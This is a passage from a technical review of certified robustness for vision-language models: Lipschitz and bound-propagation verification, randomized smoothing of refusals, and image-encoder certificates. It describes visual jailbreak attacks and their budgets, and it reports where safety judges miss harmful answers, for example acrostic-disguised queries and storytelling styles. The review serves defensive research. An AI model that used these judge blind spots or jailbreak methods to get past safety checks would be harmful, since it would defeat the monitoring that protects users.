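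Keeping L small is difficult. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid upper bound for the whole network, but ten layers with a constant of 3 each give a bound of 59,049. Researchers therefore build networks in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses matrices that rotate their input without stretching it, and operations that shift parts of the image sideways. Its ImageNet networks have 1 to 2 billion parameters, and their certified accuracy at an ℓ2 distance of 1 is up to 8% higher than that of earlier Lipschitz networks.

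The method behind LipNeXt is the only deterministic one that has reached the size of a small vision-language model. But its guarantee comes from the architecture, so a developer can't add it to an existing model, and LipNeXt has no attention layers, which vision-language models depend on. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) calls tight Lipschitz bounds for transformers a significant challenge, and also starts from a design that replaces attention with shifts.

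### Why transformers are harder

Attention is the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different tokens. For each token the network computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one token's query by another's key to get a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the average of the values under those weights:

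$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j w_{ij} v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where d is the length of the query and key vectors.

An ordinary layer multiplies uncertain values by fixed weights, but attention multiplies queries by keys, and both are uncertain because they depend on the input. If a query and a key both equal x, and x lies between −1 and 1, their product is x², which lies between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1 because it treats the two as independent. Linear methods enclose the product's curved surface between planes, and the gap widens as the ranges of the query and key grow. Multiplying two values that both depend on the input is also why ordinary attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over unbounded inputs.

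Softmax adds to the problem because IBP bounds each weight separately, which loses the constraint that the weights sum to 1. Suppose two scores each lie between −1 and 1, and the two values are both 10. The true output is always 10, because any weighted average of 10 and 10 is 10. But each weight can range from 0.12 to 0.88, so IBP bounds the output between 2.4 and 17.6.

Most transformers also normalize each token's vector by dividing it by a measure of its spread. That spread depends on the input, and if its lower bound is close to zero, the upper bound on the result becomes very large. Large models repeat attention and normalization over dozens of layers, and each layer starts from the loosened bounds of the previous one.

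Researchers have begun to deal with these operations one at a time. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) computes the exact range of the softmax average when each score may vary within its own interval. On small pictures of clothing, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.02, combining this method with CROWN raised the share of images certified for a small network from 5.6% to 14.0%. Most images remained uncertified even with the softmax step solved exactly. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes transformer verification as still "at a very early stage".

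### The largest networks verified

VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verification tools, best shows what current tools can do. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool scores 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track. Vibecheck, a verifier that two researchers built over two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

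The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the larger networks and on the transformers.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that may vary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, a classifier of ImageNet photographs | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 of 18 proved |
| Image generators, some with transformers | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 8 proved and 12 refuted, of 21 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 proved and 38 refuted, of 200 |
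| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 proved |

Parameter count alone is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The image generators are large, but only five of their input values can vary. VGG16 is a plain network with no attention. α,β-CROWN proved 15 of the 18 VGG16 properties in 9 to 26 seconds each, while the other three took about 18 minutes each.

The vision transformers are the closest to a multimodal model's image encoder, but their designers had already simplified them. They have two or three layers and use normalization that divides by fixed numbers. They classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the attacker may change each pixel value by at most one brightness step. α,β-CROWN still left 77 of the 200 tasks unproved after 100 seconds each, although these tasks were harder than average because the designers had removed images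 that simple methods could already certify or attack.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 in about a second each, but Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not expose unsound tools because it contains few properties known to be false. On other benchmarks, ACT gave ten answers that the organizers penalized as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample.

These transformers divide an image into 4 or 16 patches. Gemma 3's encoder uses 4,096, so each of its attention operations compares about 16.8 million pairs of patches, while the smaller transformers compare at most a few hundred. The smallest Gemma 3 model that accepts images has around 4 billion parameters, over 50,000 times as many as the largest of these transformers. Since the tools already fail on many images at the smaller size, they would need much tighter bounds as well as faster hardware to work on Gemma 3.

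One benchmark has "multimodal" in its name, `smart_turn_multimodal`. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck found counterexamples to all 50 of its properties, so it contributed no certificates.

### Contexts of any length

Attackers can also exploit long prompts, as in many-shot jailbreaking, where they fill the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. Most verifiers handle inputs of one fixed length and need more computation as that length grows. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, November 2026) showed that for some networks a single interval calculation can cover contexts of any length.

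They studied recurrent networks and state-space models, which read text one token at a time and store what they have read in a state of fixed size. In the simplest of these, each number h in the state changes according to

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + u_t,$$

where a_t is the share of the old value that remains, between 0 and 1, and u_t comes from the new token. Suppose a_t is always 0.9 and the attacker can move u_t by up to 0.1 in either direction. The uncertainty in h is then 0.1 after one token and 0.19 after two, and it approaches 1 without ever exceeding it. An interval of that size holds however many tokens the attacker adds.

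Whether this works depends on how a layer updates its state.

- In Mamba, in S4D-type layers with real-valued decay and in minGRU-type layers, updates have the form above. Xie and Alanwar prove that intervals then lose nothing from one token to the next, although they may still lose precision in computing a_t and u_t.
- In S4D layers with complex numbers, the state also rotates. A rotated box needs a larger upright box around it, and the enlargement compounds. In one of their examples, the true state shrinks by 15% at each step while the interval grows by about 20%. Disks avoid this, because a rotated disk keeps its shape.
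- In LSTMs and GRUs, two older designs, the bounds soon become useless. The typical change to one token that intervals could certify shrank by a factor of more than 8,000 within 16 tokens, and from 128 tokens on they certified nothing.

The certified property is the sentiment label, positive or negative, of IMDB film reviews. An attacker may replace words with listed synonyms, both in the review and in a neutral passage repeated any number of times before it. The networks have two layers of width 64. With certified training designed for long contexts, the minGRU-type model labeled 83.7% of reviews correctly, and 72.2% had a certificate that held for every number of repetitions. Mamba did worse, with accuracy below 78% in two of three training runs.

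Ordinary certified training can fail here because it uses documents of limited length. It can reduce the computed uncertainty by making parts of the state change so slowly that little uncertainty builds up before a document ends, but the uncertainty keeps growing in a longer context. Xie and Alanwar corrected this by including the unlimited context in the training objective and, in some models, also limiting how long the state could retain information.

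The models trained with that limit retained no detectable trace of a review after 4,096 neutral words, so part of their robustness to long contexts comes from a short memory. The certificates also cover a narrow set of contexts. They held for 85.5% of reviews with Mamba and 75.7% with the minGRU-type model when the preceding text was one neutral token repeated any number of times, but for no reviews when it could be any sequence drawn from eight different tokens.

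The method does not apply directly to a standard vision-language model. A transformer stores information about every earlier token, so its memory grows with the prompt and has no fixed-size state to enclose in an interval.

### What one would verify in a text generator

The easiest property to state concerns the first token of the answer. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. If z_r is the logit of a token that begins a refusal, a verifier would have to show that

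$$z_r(x') - z_k(x') > 0 \quad \text{for every permitted } x' \text{ and every other token } k.$$

This certificate has the same form as a classifier's, with the vocabulary as the list of labels. It guarantees one token if the model always picks the highest-scoring one, but it doesn't guarantee any later tokens.

One could extend the proof by certifying the second token given the first, then the third, and so on. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) does this for a different threat, altered training data, and takes the smallest budget certified for any token as the budget for the whole sequence. Applied to altered images, the same procedure would prove that an answer stays identical word for word. Safety does not require an identical answer, but the proof fails if even one token could change.

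When a token could change, the verifier has to compute separate bounds for every possible continuation. If only two tokens are possible at each step, a 100-token answer has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, about 10³⁰.

Most chatbots also choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so almost any answer has some chance of appearing. The sensible property is then a limit on the total probability of harmful answers:

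$$\Pr(\text{harmful} \mid x') \;\le\; \sum_{Y \in H} \prod_{j=1}^{L} \overline{p}_j(Y).$$

H is the set of answers that a judge labels harmful, L is the length of an answer, and p̄_j(Y) is the highest probability that any permitted input can assign to the j-th token of Y given the preceding tokens. Small errors in these limits multiply, so if each is 5% too high, the limit for a 100-token answer is about 130 times too high. The sum would also run over an enormous number of answers.

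### Bounds compared with smoothing

Smoothing is more practical than bound propagation for an existing multimodal model, because the number of runs it needs does not depend on how many layers the model has or whether it uses attention. Bound propagation also requires the weights, so only the developer could use it on a closed model.

Where bound propagation works, it can certify robustness within an ℓ∞ limit directly, without the heavy noise that smoothing would need. Its certificates still depend on correct software. In the 2026 competition, even α,β-CROWN received one penalty for an incorrect result, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. Xie and Alanwar state that their certificates apply to the exact-arithmetic version of a network, not to one deployed with ordinary 32-bit numbers.

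A small classifier that checks a large model's inputs is a more realistic target for verification than the large model itself. VNN-COMP includes a benchmark for this kind of classifier, safeNLP, whose creators suggest using verified networks as filters in front of more complex models. An existing language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. The best tools settled all 1,080 properties, proving 418 and refuting 662. But each proof covers only a box around reworded sentences that the researchers generated in advance. An attacker's rewording may fall outside the box, and no one has verified the much larger model that produces the numbers.

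## How can refusal or harmlessness be turned into something a certificate covers?

Randomized smoothing can only certify an output that wins many votes, and a vision-language model rarely gives exactly the same answer twice. If 10,000 noisy copies of an image produced 10,000 differently worded refusals, each string would get one vote and the procedure would abstain. A certificate therefore has to cover a decision with only a few possible outcomes. The system can make this decision before the model answers, at the first word, or once the answer is complete.

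### Certifying the filter or the first word

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to apply smoothing to safety. The paper deals with text, but its definitions also suit images. In each, a function f gives every noisy input a score between 0 and 1, and the smoothed function g is the average score. The certificate shows that g stays above the decision threshold τ for every permitted change to the input.

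The simplest option is to certify the safety filter. Here f is close to 1 when the filter classifies an input as harmful, and the system flags the input if g exceeds τ. The proof doesn't involve the main model, so the number of answers that model could give doesn't matter.

Developers can also set τ very low, as long as harmless inputs rarely reach it. Chen and colleagues use 0.000046, so the system flags a prompt if about one in 22,000 of its noisy copies looks harmful. They chose this value by running the filter on 100,000 noisy copies of each prompt in a set of ordinary prompts. If the filter flags none of a prompt's copies, its true flagging rate for that prompt is below 0.000046 with 99% confidence. They didn't test the threshold on a separate set of harmless prompts, so the false-alarm rate in ordinary use is unknown.

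Their second option is to certify that the model does not begin its answer with "sure", the opening that many attacks try to force. The score f is the probability that the first token is anything else, and the threshold τ is 1 − 1/|V|, where |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. If f is above τ, "sure" has a probability below 1/|V| and cannot be the most likely first token, because the most likely token always has a probability of at least 1/|V|.

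With 100,000 tokens, τ is 0.99999, which is very hard to certify. Even if every noisy copy scored 1, a lower bound with 99.9% confidence would need about 690,000 copies to pass that threshold.

The proof would also be of little use, because an attacker can aim for a different opening, and the first word, like an apology, doesn't determine whether the rest of the answer is harmful.

### Labeling the finished answer

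The third option is to let the model finish its answer and have a judge label it. Seferis and colleagues developed this approach for images. They keep the text of the request fixed, add noise to the image, and let the model answer each noisy copy. A second language model, Gemma 2 in their experiments, labels each answer harmful or harmless. Because there are only two labels, ordinary smoothing applies. If most answers are harmless, the certificate gives a radius around the image within which most answers stay harmless.

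The proof treats the model and the judge together as the base model, so it needs no assumption about the judge's accuracy to support a claim about the judge's labels. That assumption is necessary to conclude that the answers are actually harmless.

A judge can also check for refusal, and a list of typical refusal phrases may be enough for that. Chen and colleagues use such a list to score attacks, but caution that it does not measure harm. A model can use refusal phrases more often than another and still give more unsafe answers. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested four large models on 9,415 risky Chinese-language queries each. Kimi-K2.5 used refusal phrases in 32% of its answers and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 12%, yet 28% of Kimi-K2.5's answers were unsafe, compared with 24% of DeepSeek-V3.2's.

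Certificates for finished answers are very weak when the text has been altered. Suppose the noise hides each token with probability β, and an attacker has changed d tokens. Only the noisy copies that hide all d changed tokens, a fraction β^d of the total, are certain to look like copies of the original prompt. Even if every answer to the original prompt was safe, the proof guarantees only that a fraction β^d of answers will be safe after the attack. With β = 0.25 and two changed tokens, that is about 6%.

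A guarantee that the answer will be safe at least 6% of the time is useless, but the same 6% is more than enough for a filter with a threshold of 0.000046, so Chen and colleagues certify only filters in their experiments. Gaussian noise on images allows stronger guarantees because the noisy copies of two similar images overlap heavily.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Seferis and colleagues also propose a vote that doesn't need the labels "harmful" and "harmless". The system stores the first answer with one vote. A language model then checks whether each new answer means the same as a stored one. If it does, the stored answer gains a vote; otherwise, the system stores the new answer separately. The system finally returns the stored answer with the most votes.

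As described, the procedure lacks the fresh second batch of votes that Cohen and colleagues require, and its groups can depend on which answers come first. It would avoid both problems if it picked one answer from a first batch, then counted how many answers in a fresh batch mean the same thing.

The certificate guarantees that the answer's meaning stays the same, which is more than safety requires. Suppose 40% of the answers refuse, 35% give safe general advice and 25% are harmful. No meaning has a majority, so the majority rule can't certify anything. A vote between "harmful" and "harmless" would succeed, because 75% of the answers are harmless.

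A vision-language-action model turns camera images and instructions into robot commands. Certification is easier when a robot accepts only a short list of commands, as a service robot may, such as "base-forward", "gripper-open" and "arm-raise". Seferis and colleagues treat each command as a class and use a simple program to correct typing errors. The robot can carry out the winning command, so the certified output is the one that takes effect. But the method can certify a wrong command, because it doesn't check whether the command is correct.

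### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Let p be the true share of harmless answers among the noisy copies, and q the share that the judge labels harmless. Seferis and colleagues assume that the judge mislabels each answer with the same probability ε, whether the answer is harmful or harmless. (Here ε is an error rate, not an attack distance.) Then

$$q = p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\varepsilon, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

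If the judge is wrong 10% of the time and labels 74% of answers harmless, the true share is 80%. Such errors pull the reported share toward one half, because the larger group has more answers to mislabel. A reported majority therefore understates the true one. Seferis and colleagues conclude that the certificate remains valid even when the error rate is unknown, as long as it is below one half. The reported share q can replace the true share p, and the certified radius will, if anything, be too small.

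The formula requires the exact error rate, not just an upper limit. If a developer cautiously assumes a 20% error rate, the same 74% gives a true share of 90%, which is too high if the judge is wrong only 10% of the time.

A more serious difficulty is that real judges do not make both kinds of error equally often. Let a be the share of harmful answers that the judge passes as harmless, and b the share of harmless answers that it flags as harmful. Then

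$$q = p(1-b) + (1-p)a.$$

Suppose that only 45% of the noisy answers are harmless, and that the judge labels all of these correctly but also passes 30% of the harmful ones. It then labels 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.30 = 61.5% of the answers harmless. With 10,000 votes and σ = 0.5, the system certifies harmlessness with a radius of 0.13, although most of the answers are harmful. The judge is wrong about only 16.5% of the answers, far below one half. It would still label a majority harmless if the true share were only 29%.

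To establish a true majority, the reported share has to exceed (1 + a − b)/2, which is 65% in this example. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, derive the general rule for a related problem, testing whether a model's overall failure rate is below a limit t. The share of answers that the judge flags must be below

$$\text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,t,$$

where TPR, the true positive rate, is 1 − a and FPR, the false positive rate, is b. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also models a judge with these two separate rates.

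The rates aren't known exactly, so Feng and colleagues estimate them from human-labeled answers and make the test stricter to allow for estimation error. Suppose the 30% in the example came from 100 human-labeled harmful answers, and b was known to be zero. To keep the chance of wrongly finding a harmless majority at 0.1%, the reported share would have to exceed about 72%.

The rates only need to be accurate for answers to noisy copies of the unattacked image. Once p has a valid lower bound on those copies, the smoothing proof extends it to every image within the radius, because the proof holds for any base model, including a hypothetical one with a perfect judge. An attacker therefore can't break the guarantee by altering the image to confuse the judge.

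However, the attacker can choose the request, and error rates vary from one request to another. An average of 24% could mean that the judge misses about a quarter of the harmful answers to every request, or all the harmful answers to about a quarter of the requests. In the second case, the correction would still allow false certificates for those requests.

### How often judges err, and in which direction

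Several recent studies found that judges miss harmful answers much more often than they flag harmless ones. For the FAR.AI report *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared their automated judge with experts on 600 answers to requests about weapons and cyberattacks. The judge missed 58 of the 246 answers that gave real help (23.6%), but wrongly flagged only 8 of the other 354 (2.3%). It missed 11% in cybersecurity and 33% in biology.

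Error rates also depend heavily on the test. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four safety judges on 100 answers, then on versions that a language model had rewritten in other styles. A storytelling style barely changed how people judged the answers, but it raised the share of harmful answers that one judge missed from 12% to 36%. *Who Judges the Judges?* tested seven judges on 35,508 answers to disguised queries. Its reference labels came mostly from other AI models, and experts checked a sample.

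The last column of the table applies the formula (1 + a − b)/2 and ignores sampling error.

| Judge and test | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers flagged | Reported harmless share needed for a true majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, original answers (Eiras and colleagues) | 2% | 12% | 45% |
| WildGuard, storytelling style (Eiras and colleagues) | 12% | 6% | 53% |
| FAR.AI's judge (Timm and colleagues) | 24% | 2% | 61% |
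| YuFeng-XGuard, disguised queries (*Who Judges the Judges?*) | 36% | 12% | 62% |
| WildGuard, disguised queries (*Who Judges the Judges?*) | 77% | 3% | 87% |

WildGuard was the most accurate of the four judges on the original answers but missed most of the harmful answers to disguised queries. A developer who had measured its errors on the first test would accept a reported majority of 50% when 87% was needed. YuFeng-XGuard missed the fewest harmful answers of the seven judges. PolyGuard flagged 69% of the harmless answers but only 43% of the harmful ones, so more flags from it would suggest the answers were safer.

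The seven judges did worst when the query asked for lines whose first letters spelled out the harmful content, and each missed at least 86% of the unsafe answers to these queries. On undisguised queries, most judges disagreed with the reference labels in fewer than 8% of cases in most categories of harm.

*Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini-3-Flash as judges of answers to combined image and text inputs, using 400 cases. Even with access to the image, they caught only 34% and 32% of the unsafe answers. Adding a human-written reference answer raised these figures to 70% and 48%, but it also made GPT-4o flag safe replies for being brief, such as a simple "no". A certification system that relied on such references would need someone to write one for each request.

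Some judges instead flag harmless answers as harmful. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people checked 6,642 answers to adversarial prompts, all of which one judge had flagged as harmful, and found that only 1,437 were. The sample contains no answers that the judge had passed, so it can't show how many harmful answers the judge missed. False alarms make certificates of harmlessness rarer or smaller, but they don't create false certificates.

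Combining several judges may not help much. In the same study, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on a balanced selection of these answers. For some types of harmful request, they agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. This pattern makes an average error rate unreliable for certifying a single request.

Part of the disagreement concerns what counts as harm. *MUSE* (2026) measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Under one way of separating harmful from harmless, kappa was 0.61 between GPT-5.2 and human labelers, but only 0.56 among the labelers themselves. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were generally poor at identifying unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at identifying explicit violence.

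Giving the judge a precise definition does not reliably solve this. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when given a definition of safety that conflicted with their built-in one. A certificate of harmlessness may therefore reflect the judge's own standard even if the developer has specified another.

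A judge can reduce its errors by withholding uncertain verdicts. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human labels to set an uncertainty limit, so that the error rate among the verdicts the judge gives stays below a chosen level with high confidence. If that level is 5% and the system counts every withheld verdict as "harmful", the reported harmless share can be at most five points too high, so a reported share of 55% is enough for a true majority. But the 5% is again an average over many requests, so the judge could still be wrong about most answers to a single request.

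### From a certified label to an answer

A vote on labels produces a label such as "harmless", but the user needs an answer. Seferis and colleagues acknowledge that their smoothed system returns a different kind of output from the original model. A developer has to add a rule for choosing the text, and that rule determines how much the certificate protects the user.

Returning the model's answer to the original image whenever the vote is "harmless" does not guarantee that the answer is harmless. Noise may disable a visual jailbreak in nearly every copy, so the vote is "harmless", while the original image still triggers a harmful answer, which the system then returns.

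Another rule is to return the answer to one noisy copy, chosen at random. The certificate limits how often that answer is harmful, but a majority certificate allows harmful answers almost half the time. If 9,900 of 10,000 answers are harmless and σ is 0.5, an attack of length 0.5 could make up to 11% of answers harmful. At that rate, an attacker who submitted the altered image 20 times would have about a 90% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

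Raising τ reduces this risk but also reduces the radius. With 10,000 votes and σ = 0.5, the largest possible radius is 1.60 if more than half of the answers must be harmless, 0.44 if at least 99% must be, and 0.05 if at least 99.9% must be.

The system could instead choose only among answers that the judge labeled harmless, but the user's safety would then depend on the judge again. In the example where the judge passes 30% of the harmful answers, 27% of the answers labeled harmless are harmful. Returning the most common meaning has a similar weakness, since a judge must decide which answers match. Under either rule, the user also gets an answer based on a noisy image, which may be wrong about details hidden by the noise.

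A simpler solution for refusals is to have the system send a fixed refusal message whenever most of the answers are refusals or the vote is too close to decide. Within the certified radius, the user then receives that message, except with the small probability fixed in advance. The judge's errors can't put harmful text into the message, although they can affect which requests the system refuses. A certified safety filter that sends a fixed refusal has the same advantage and doesn't require the main model to write thousands of answers first.

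## What has been certified when an attacker alters the image?

Researchers have certified a complete vision-language model against small changes to the image by having a judge label its answers "harmful" or "harmless". The certified distance from the original image is at most about 1.6, while published image jailbreaks of such models often allow distances of 24 or more. Other work certifies only the image encoder, or only the steps after it.

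### Harmless answers from LLaVA

Seferis and colleagues based their experiments on a visual jailbreak that Qi and colleagues published in 2024. The attacker adjusts the pixels of an ordinary picture until the model complies with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The picture can be unrelated to the requests. The 40 test requests include one for instructions on robbing a bank and one for a tweet explaining why COVID-19 is a hoax.

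Seferis and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model. For each request, they tried to certify the label "harmless" with Gemma 2 as the judge, σ = 0.5, α = 0.001 and up to 10,000 noisy copies of the image. The judge received only the answer, without the request or the image, so it lacked the context needed to interpret a short reply such as "yes, that would work".

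For most requests, the great majority of answers were harmless. Seferis and colleagues describe the average certified radius as similar to that of image classifiers. They plot the results for four requests separately, and one of these got no certificate because most of LLaVA's answers to it were harmful. Smoothing can't fix this, since it only makes the majority outcome stable.

They repeated the experiment with σ = 0.25 and σ = 1.0, with Llama 3.2 in place of LLaVA, and with pictures of unethical or illegal activities that they matched to the requests. Llama 3.2 gave harmless answers even more consistently, which they attribute to its stronger safety training.

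In all these tests the text of the request is harmful, and heavy noise hides much of the image. A model that refuses because of the text will refuse on nearly every noisy copy, whatever the image shows. The certificates therefore probably reflect how consistently the model refuses the text when the image is barely visible. They are weaker evidence about requests whose harm lies in the image, such as harmless text paired with an image that contains dangerous written instructions.

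The tests also included no harmless requests, so they don't show how useful the smoothed system would be. Adding noise can reduce that usefulness. In *Feature-Space Smoothing*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that Gaussian noise alone reduced the captioning accuracy of the older LLaVA-1.5 from 92% to 69%.

### How many samples are enough

Certifying a model that writes whole answers is expensive, so Seferis and colleagues worked out how much of the radius survives when the system uses fewer samples. The lower bound on p_A lies below the observed share by a margin of error of roughly

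$$z\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n}},$$

where z is 3.29 for α = 0.001. They converted this margin into a loss of radius and averaged it over requests, assuming that p_A is above 0.7 for nearly all of them. The average radius from n samples, as a fraction of the average radius from a larger number N, is then about

$$\frac{R_n}{R_N} \approx \frac{1 - 1.64\,z/\sqrt{n}}{1 - 1.64\,z/\sqrt{N}}.$$

For 100 samples relative to 10,000, the formula gives 49%, and the experiments gave about 50%. For 100 relative to 1,000, the formula gives 56%, and the experiments about 60%. Certified accuracy, here the share of requests certified as harmless at a given radius, fell less. Using 80 to 100 samples lowered it by about 15% of its value with 10,000.

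Seferis and colleagues also apply the formula to single requests, where it is less reliable. If 99% of the answers to a request are harmless, 100 samples give about 60% of the radius that 10,000 would. If only 70% are harmless, 100 samples give about a fifth of it. The formula is therefore better for planning an experiment than for predicting the certificate of a borderline request. A small first batch can still save time by identifying requests that have no chance of a certificate, such as the one that failed.

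The noisy copies don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can process many at once. On four A100 processors, certification took 1.6 seconds with up to about 50 samples, nearly the same as a single answer, 2.8 seconds with 100 samples, and 38 seconds with 1,000. At that rate, 10,000 samples would take more than six minutes. Seferis and colleagues caution that the first 50 samples may add more time in a commercial service, where other users' requests already occupy the same processors.

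Fewer samples also lower the largest radius that a unanimous vote can certify. At σ = 0.5, this limit is 1.60 with 10,000 samples, 1.23 with 1,000 and 0.75 with 100. The 100-sample version, which is fast enough for a chatbot, can certify less than half the radius that the 10,000-sample version can.

### Certified distances and attack budgets

Attacks on vision-language models usually have an ℓ∞ limit, stated as a fraction of the 255 brightness steps. Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks*, tested two such attacks. VisualAdv, their name for the attack of Qi and colleagues, changes an image to make the model more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences. They ran it with limits of 16/255 and 128/255. ImgJP, which they ran with a limit of 16/255, makes the model more likely to begin its answer with agreement.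 *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses limits of 32/255 and 64/255.

The table converts these limits to ℓ2 distances for comparison with the certificates. The distances are for a 224 × 224 color image with pixel values from 0 to 1 and an attacker who changes every value by the full amount.

| Certificate or attack | ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|
| Largest certificate, σ = 0.5, 100 samples | 0.75 |
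| Largest certificate, σ = 0.5, 10,000 samples | 1.60 |
| Attack with a limit of 16/255 | 24.3 |
| Attack with a limit of 32/255 | 48.7 |
| Attack with a limit of 64/255 | 97.4 |
| Attack with a limit of 128/255 | 194.8 |

The weakest of these attacks can move the image about 15 times as far as the largest certificate allows. As an ℓ∞ limit, a radius of 1.60 covers changes of about one brightness step per pixel, while the attacker is allowed 16. An attacker may not use the full allowance at every pixel, but even if the changes were spread evenly between −16 and +16 steps, the distance would be about 14, still far above the certified 1.60.

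Seferis and colleagues state neither the image size nor the scale of the pixel values, so the comparison relies on assumptions about both, which favor the certificates. On a 336 × 336 image, the 16/255 attack could cover a distance of 36.5, while the largest certificate would stay at 1.60. If the researchers added the noise after the usual rescaling of colors for the encoder, the certified distance would be smaller than 1.60 on the scale used here.

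More noise would not close the gap, since a radius of 24.3 would require σ = 7.6 even with 10,000 unanimous votes.

Seferis and colleagues say their method provably defends against state-of-the-art attacks on aligned models, but under the assumptions in the table, the proof guarantees protection only against much weaker versions of those attacks. The smoothed system may well resist the full-strength versions too, because the noise moves the image much farther than most of these attacks do and could drown out the attacker's pattern. But their experiments report certified radii and accuracy, not how often attacks succeed against the smoothed system.

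Attacks of this size work on unprotected models. Hossain and Imteaj used MiniGPT-4 to make ImgJP images, then gave them to two versions of a different model, LLaVA, along with 25 harmful instructions. With changes to the image limited to 16/255, the attack succeeded 28% of the time on the larger version and 34% on the smaller one.

### Certifying the image encoder

A full certification run requires a complete answer for every noisy copy. Xia and colleagues avoid this by smoothing only the image encoder. Their certificate shows that the vector for an altered image must point in a similar direction to the vector for the original.

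They measure this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites. The encoder f produces a vector of length 1, and the smoothed encoder f̂ averages this vector over noisy copies of the image. The certificate depends on a score S, which measures how much noise disturbs the encoder:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \text{average of } \cos\big(f(x+z),\, f(x)\big)\right).$$

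The score converts the average similarity to a scale from 0 to 1, so that it can take the place of a probability in the smoothing proof. If an attacker moves the image by at most ε, then

$$\cos\big(\hat f(x'),\, f(x)\big) \;\ge\; 2\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(S) - \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right) - 1.$$

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the noisy copies have an average similarity of 0.9 to the original, so that S is 0.95. An alteration of length 0.25 then leaves a similarity of at least 0.75. At length 0.5 the guarantee falls to 0.48, and at length 1.0 it is −0.28, which excludes very little. Xia and colleagues use a similarity of 0.5 as their usual standard, and the image radius for that standard is

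$$R = \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(S) - \Phi^{-1}(0.75)\right),$$

or 0.49 in this example.

Ordinary encoders score low because noise strongly disturbs them, so Xia and colleagues add a small denoiser before the encoder and a correction network after it, and leave the encoder unchanged. They tested three encoders on 2,500 ImageNet photographs at σ = 0.5. The additions raised the average radius from 0.10 to 0.46 for CLIP, from 0.13 to 0.51 for SigLIP 2, and from 0.01 to 0.36 for EVA-CLIP.

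These figures need some allowance for sampling error. Xia and colleagues estimate S from 10,000 noisy copies, but they describe a lower confidence bound only for the ordinary smoothing they use as a comparison. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, would lower an estimated S of 0.95 to 0.931 at 99.9% confidence, and the radius in the example would then fall from 0.49 to 0.40.

They also attacked the protected encoders directly, trying to reduce the similarity as far as possible. The table gives the share of images for which the protected CLIP encoder kept a similarity above 0.5.

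| ℓ2 distance | Certified | Under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 94.3% | – |
| 0.5 | 37.2% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 0.8% | – |
| 1 | at most 0.8% | 100% |
| 2 | at most 0.8% | 98.0% |
| 4 | at most 0.8% | 58.2% |
| 8 | at most 0.8% | 5.4% |
| 16 | at most 0.8% | 0.6% |

The certificates are conservative, since almost every image withstood the attack at an ℓ2 distance of 2. Better proofs could certify larger distances, but for this encoder and this standard of similarity, they could not cover all attacks that change each pixel value by up to 16/255 for almost any of the images. That would take an ℓ2 certificate of 24.3, and the attack already succeeded on nearly every image at a distance of 16.

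### Labels from CLIP and medical models

Similar vectors are enough to certify a decision when a simple rule connects the vectors to the decision. CLIP, for example, can classify a picture by comparing its vector with the vectors of several captions and choosing the closest caption. Suppose the picture has a similarity of a to the right caption and b to a rival, and the two captions have a similarity of ρ to each other. Xia and colleagues show that the right caption stays ahead of this rival if the vector for the altered picture has a similarity to the original above

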